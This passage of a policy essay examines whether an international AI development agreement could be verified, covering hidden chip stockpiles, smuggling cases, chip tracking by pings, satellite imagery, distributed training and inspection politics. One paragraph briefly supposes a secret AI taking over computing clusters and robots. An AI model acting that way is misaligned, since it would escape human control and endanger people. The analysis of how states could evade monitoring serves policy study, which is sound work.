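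The AI Futures Project has a good reason for its lower share, since the secret effort in its scenario has one year to gather chips, whereas smugglers had two or more. But the estimate assumes competent American enforcement, which the record of export controls gives little reason to expect. Neither group has measured anything, and the AI Futures Project's members had differing intuitions about hidden projects while writing the scenario. Given both the forecasts and the smuggling record, a reasonable range for a deal made in the next few years would be 0.5 to 3%.

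### The same chips in a race and in a shutdown

Hidden chips matter much less when everyone else is still developing AI. In *AI 2040*, about half of the 200 million H100e in early 2029 go to AI research and development, so a hidden project with 500,000 H100e has 1/200 of that compute. In the scenario, the United States and China then let monitored compute grow while slowing algorithmic research, partly because inspectors can guard chips more easily than they can keep ideas from leaking.

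A member of the team, commenting under Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, said a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives such a project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected. *Five counterintuitive insights*, written by one of the co-authors, puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%. The second estimate covers a broader event, so the two need not conflict. Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden 1.5% of compute would take more than a decade to bring a decisive advantage.

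The AI Futures Project describes a case where 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one if all other training stopped in 2030. By 2040, the secret project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would then be equivalent to between 2.7 × 10²⁷ and 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2030 algorithms. Under MIRI's rules, the largest legal training run would still be 10²⁴ FLOP.

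A critic of the plan replied that most GPUs break after about five years, and that spies would probably find the project anyway (he put the chance at over 70%). He also argued that a secret AI would be less dangerous after a shutdown that dismantled the chip industry, because it would have to build the huge computing clusters and robots that it could take over under Plan A, and people would notice.

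The point about robots is good, but it assumes the AI needs them. The other two points are weaker. Wear shrinks a hidden supply of chips only if the state can't replace them, and a 70% chance of discovery is less reassuring if discovery takes ten years, as the history of secret nuclear programs suggests it might.

Letting monitored compute grow has costs of its own. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) much faster if the deal collapsed. Openness about research would also help a secret project. The co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that if companies had to publish their training code and algorithms, covert projects could use 38% of all progress, compared with 7% under the tightest security he considers. (His table labels 67% of algorithmic progress as "defended", but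 the 38% only works out if that is the share that leaks.)

Growth in the world's stock of chips also makes it harder to rule out a fixed amount of hidden compute. To be sure that nobody is hiding a million H100e, the parties must account for 95% of the chips when the world has 20 million, but 99.5% when it has 200 million.

Whether that goal makes sense depends on what the parties fear. A government that mainly worries about falling behind its rival can tolerate a million hidden chips if the monitored projects have a hundred million. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence, so in its view a million hidden chips are just as dangerous no matter how many others are monitored.

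## Whether checks and penalties could make an agreement hold

Informants, journalists and intelligence services exposed most of the hidden violations in the past cases. An agreement could add checks that depend less on luck. Some of the proposed checks would work today, but others exist only as designs. A government that suspects the inspectors of spying would have to accept each check, and somebody would have to act on what the inspectors found.

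### Counting chips and visiting them

Inspectors could start by building an inventory of AI chips, recording each new chip as it left the factory and adding the existing chips that owners declared. They would then confirm at intervals that each chip was still where its owner said. Scher and Thiergart would also look for secret data centres, but would rely more on tracking chips, partly because chips come from a few suppliers and are more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would limit.

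Inspecting chip factories has a Cold War precedent. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Chips are small enough to carry out in a pocket, so inspectors would have to watch the gate and also compare the silicon going in with the finished chips and rejects coming out.

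Nobody has such an inventory in 2026. An inventory would probably have exposed Megaspeed sooner, because Nvidia's count came two years after Megaspeed started buying. If auditors had matched deliveries to working machines every quarter, a gap of 50,000 chips could not have built up unnoticed. The inventory would have missed the Huawei dies, which TSMC recorded under the wrong customer, and would also miss any chips that a state hid before the count began.

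Somebody also has to check the inventory in person by switching on a random sample of servers, which would have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case. If an operator has sold 5% of a site's servers and replaced them with dummies, an inspector who tests 59 servers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, whether the site holds 2,000 servers or 20,000.

The timing of visits matters too. The Chip Security Act, an American bill on tracking exported chips, lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this does not require random or short-notice visits, so an operator could remove the evidence first. Random visits would help at registered sites, but they would miss an unlisted site, as Fordow was.

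### Chips that report where they are

A chip can also help prove its own location. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 km away by cable. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

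An operator who has extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could use a cheap device in Singapore to send responses that appear to come from that chip. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the options with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They judged five kinds of check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings passed. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software and satellite positioning fell short on security. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, and says pings have serious limitations.

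Pings would have worked well in the Supermicro case, because dummy servers cannot respond and the real ones would have responded from too far away or not at all. With a monthly check, the Commerce Department could have had a lead within weeks of the first diversion, instead of waiting for a company's compliance team to suspect something. A missing response alone would not have proved diversion, since chips that are broken or in storage don't respond either.

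Location pings would not have revealed Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Under an agreement, a state with a secret data centre would keep it off the internet. The other side would learn that some registered chips had stopped responding to pings, but not where they were, and it would learn nothing about unregistered chips.

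### Nvidia's software and American law

Location verification seems close to ready for enforcing export controls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap in the near future. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that working prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called such software "technically feasible to develop".

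The industry is more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because it reports to the chips' owner, it would be of limited use if the owner were smuggling them.

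As of early December 2026, no American law required location checks on exported chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists the Chip Security Act among three bills likely to join the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects all three bills to become law by the end of the year.

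The Chip Security Act might not lead to pings. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms. These include inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is a signed statement, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly produced false paperwork. The bill also covers only exported chips, but China would want to check the chips that stay in the United States.

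American authorities have been hiding location trackers in some shipments that they think smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. This can work against a careless smuggler, but a logistics firm that repacks the servers may find the tracker.

### Satellite images and power supplies

Anyone can already buy satellite images of data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for: a large, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and clusters of cooling towers with big circular fans. In two case studies, the images did not match what the companies had announced. Satellite images are therefore useful for checking declarations, but they don't show the number or type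 of chips in a building.

The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which hold 50,000 to 100,000 H100e at one megawatt per thousand. Smaller centres are harder to recognise, and searching for them with commercial satellite images would be expensive. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, at which a single sweep of China would cost about $144 million, and the sharpest images cost many times more. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, but they also have to know what to look for.

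Power records could narrow the search. A utility's records show which customers draw ten megawatts day and night, and an inspector with access to them could ask each customer why. Such records would probably have exposed Company-1's false leases in the Supermicro case. But a cheating government could falsify its grid's records or give a secret site its own generators. Syria's disguised reactor shows how long a state can hide the purpose of a building, even after foreign analysts have noticed it.

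### Why many small sites are harder to find than one big one

AI developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. At each step, every group of chips calculates changes to the model's internal numbers, and the groups then average their changes. For a model with a trillion numbers, at one byte each, every exchange involves a terabyte of data, which takes more than five minutes to send over a link of 25 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips are idle 97% of the time.

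Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send only a compressed version of its changes. If the sites exchange data every 30 steps and compress it a hundredfold, each exchange takes about three seconds and happens once every five minutes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which may make the final model worse. Nobody had tried this at the largest scales, so MIRI extrapolated from published experiments to estimate how well it would work there.

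If training can be spread across small sites, an evader doesn't need a building that looks like a data centre, and inspectors who find one site learn much less. MIRI's original draft applied its 16-H100e limit to several sites together if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joined them, or if they worked on the same job. The draft therefore already banned such training over slower links, but the owner of a small site could deny taking part. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret network and require five times as many sites. Inspectors might also trace data traffic from one site to the others, although an evader could disguise it.

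In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume the worst case, in which training across scattered sites loses almost no efficiency. An agreement would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### What the chips are doing

Many agreements would allow some uses of a chip and forbid others, so inspectors would need to know what the chip was computing. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

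| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the other's chips |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted copies the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared work explains them | Technical problems remain unsolved |
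| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the results |

The last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues think nobody could verify rules on data centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

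Sensors would help inspectors account for how a site's chips are used. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what it ran, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the work on computers they trust and compare the results. Suppose the declared work accounts for all but 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the total. At 35% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, that is enough for about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is well below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but about eight months of such gaps would reach the limit, so even small accounting errors matter when the limit is this low.

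A cruder approach is to restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the data that training requires. This approach needs physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and it doesn't require inspecting anyone's code.

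Checks on use could have exposed Megaspeed's rentals if they had identified the customer behind each job, but they would have done nothing about servers that Company-1 had already sent to China.

### Informants and spies

Rewards might bring some informants forward earlier. In the Toshiba case, the dismissed employee went to the authorities three years after the first machines left Japan. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). At that point the House still had to approve it.

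MIRI expects somebody in a secret training network to talk, but that depends on how likely each person is to do so. Suppose 500 people know about a project and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 92%, but it falls to 22% if each person's chance is 0.05%. A security service that picks its staff carefully and watches their families might get each person's chance that low. Nothing public suggests that anyone inside North Korea's programme revealed the enrichment hall at Yongbyon before the government showed it to visitors.

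Intelligence agencies have the best record of finding closed sites, but they are slow to share what they know. American and British officials watched Khan supply Libya for more than three years. An agreement would still depend heavily on these agencies, because intelligence is the only one of these checks that doesn't need a list of sites or the host's cooperation.

### Inspecting without giving away secrets

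In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

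Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general explanation for such failures in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will sign only if it can see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if the access needed to reassure one side is safe for the other to give, and often it isn't. The problem is worst when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side. Iran made a version of this argument in 2026, citing the threat of attack as its reason for keeping inspectors away from its uranium.

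Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask which technologies make this worse. They focus on how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors need to look, and on how far the technology is mixed into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Missile silos are easy to identify as military and are largely separate from other activities, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. Fermenters are harder to inspect safely because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around them may hold many trade secrets.

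Daley places AI chips between the two. A big cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same machines may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work, and how a leading company trains its models.

This suggests that states would more easily accept an agreement on the number and location of chips than one on their use, because a count reveals much less than a log of computations. Locations are still sensitive, since they could give an enemy a list of targets. Scher and Thiergart note that pings might reveal only a chip's general location, which would reduce that risk.

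Each side would also worry about the security of the monitoring equipment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location features could make American chips less secure. If an American group has that concern about an American requirement, a Chinese ministry would presumably have it about Nvidia's software. Harack and colleagues would reduce the problem by installing simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres. A separate data centre, inspected by both sides, would check the records and disclose only whether they showed compliance, but nobody has built such a facility.

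Daley thinks better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run would also be good at extracting secrets from innocent records, including records collected years earlier. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which will make its rival less certain and lead it to demand more access, and the cycle will repeat. He proposes testing in advance exactly what each tool leaks and letting the inspected side audit what inspectors keep. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. The risk of leaks is an obstacle to checks on how chips are used, but less of one to a count of chips by inspectors who never see the code.

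### Who declares a breach

Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that, 95% of the time, treaties between two states let each inspect the other, whereas agreements among many states use inspectors from an institution almost half the time. A deal between the United States and China would therefore probably leave each country to accuse the other of violations. Under MIRI's plan, for example, either country could demand an inspection of a suspicious site. An accusation from a neutral body would be harder to dismiss, but Russia's veto ended the UN panel on North Korea, and a great power could try to do the same to a new inspectorate.

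States are also reluctant to accuse each other of violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments have historically not used their right to demand special inspections when the violator had a powerful ally. They propose that anomalies in power use, chip sales or cloud computing records should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

Automatic triggers would produce many false alarms. If inspectors monitored 2,000 sites and tested the data from each one weekly, and one test in a thousand was wrong, they would make about 100 fruitless visits a year. That is manageable, given that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Staffing would be harder, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

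The source of the data matters more than the number of automatic triggers. The UN's cap on North Korean fuel had an automatic trigger, but it relied on suppliers' reports. A trigger for AI chips would need data that the accused state doesn't control, and the agreement would have to treat refusing an inspection as a breach.

Penalties are the least developed part of these proposals. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps, such as extra inspections and then the loss of access to each other's markets. These steps would hurt both sides, and buyers outside the agreement could reduce their effect, as China did by buying Iran's oil. The United States could also cut off China's supply of advanced chips, which would be quick and do fairly little harm to the United States. But it can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds. If Congress bans Blackwell sales,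 the United States would have to allow them under the agreement before it could use them as leverage. A cut-off would also do nothing about the hidden chips, and it would matter less as China's own factories improved.

### Whether fear of the outcome would be enough

Optimists expect governments to behave differently once they are frightened. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. If both governments believed that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, neither would gain by building one in secret. Each would also have a strong reason to let inspectors in and to punish cheating, however much the punishment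 hurt trade.

Sceptics reply that governments have to fear the right thing. If a government thinks that a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, more powerful AI makes cheating more attractive. Daley, who supports limited monitoring, concedes that a country expecting such a lead would have little reason to join. The sceptics also expect endless disputes over proof. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, shows that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. The method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions, and the opponents chose the most alarming ones. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way to hide a chip. A 90-day training run would be over long before the argument ended. Daley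 writes that monitoring "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a run after somebody has copied the model.

Optimists answer that inspectors don't have to prove what a hidden cluster computed if having one is already a violation. They can also say that a cheat has to gather chips, power and staff for months or years before a run, which gives several independent checks a good chance of noticing. If three independent checks each had a 40% chance, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. A sceptic would say that the checks are not independent where it matters most. A site whose chips were never registered would escape the inventory, the random inspections and the pings all at once, leaving only satellites, informants and spies to find it. The sceptics have the stronger argument about such sites, and the optimists have the stronger one about declared sites and new chips.

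The optimists' historical example also only partly supports them. Less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the superpowers signed a nuclear test ban that left out the tests they could not verify from a distance. They let each other's inspectors live at their factory gates only under a treaty they signed 25 years after the crisis.
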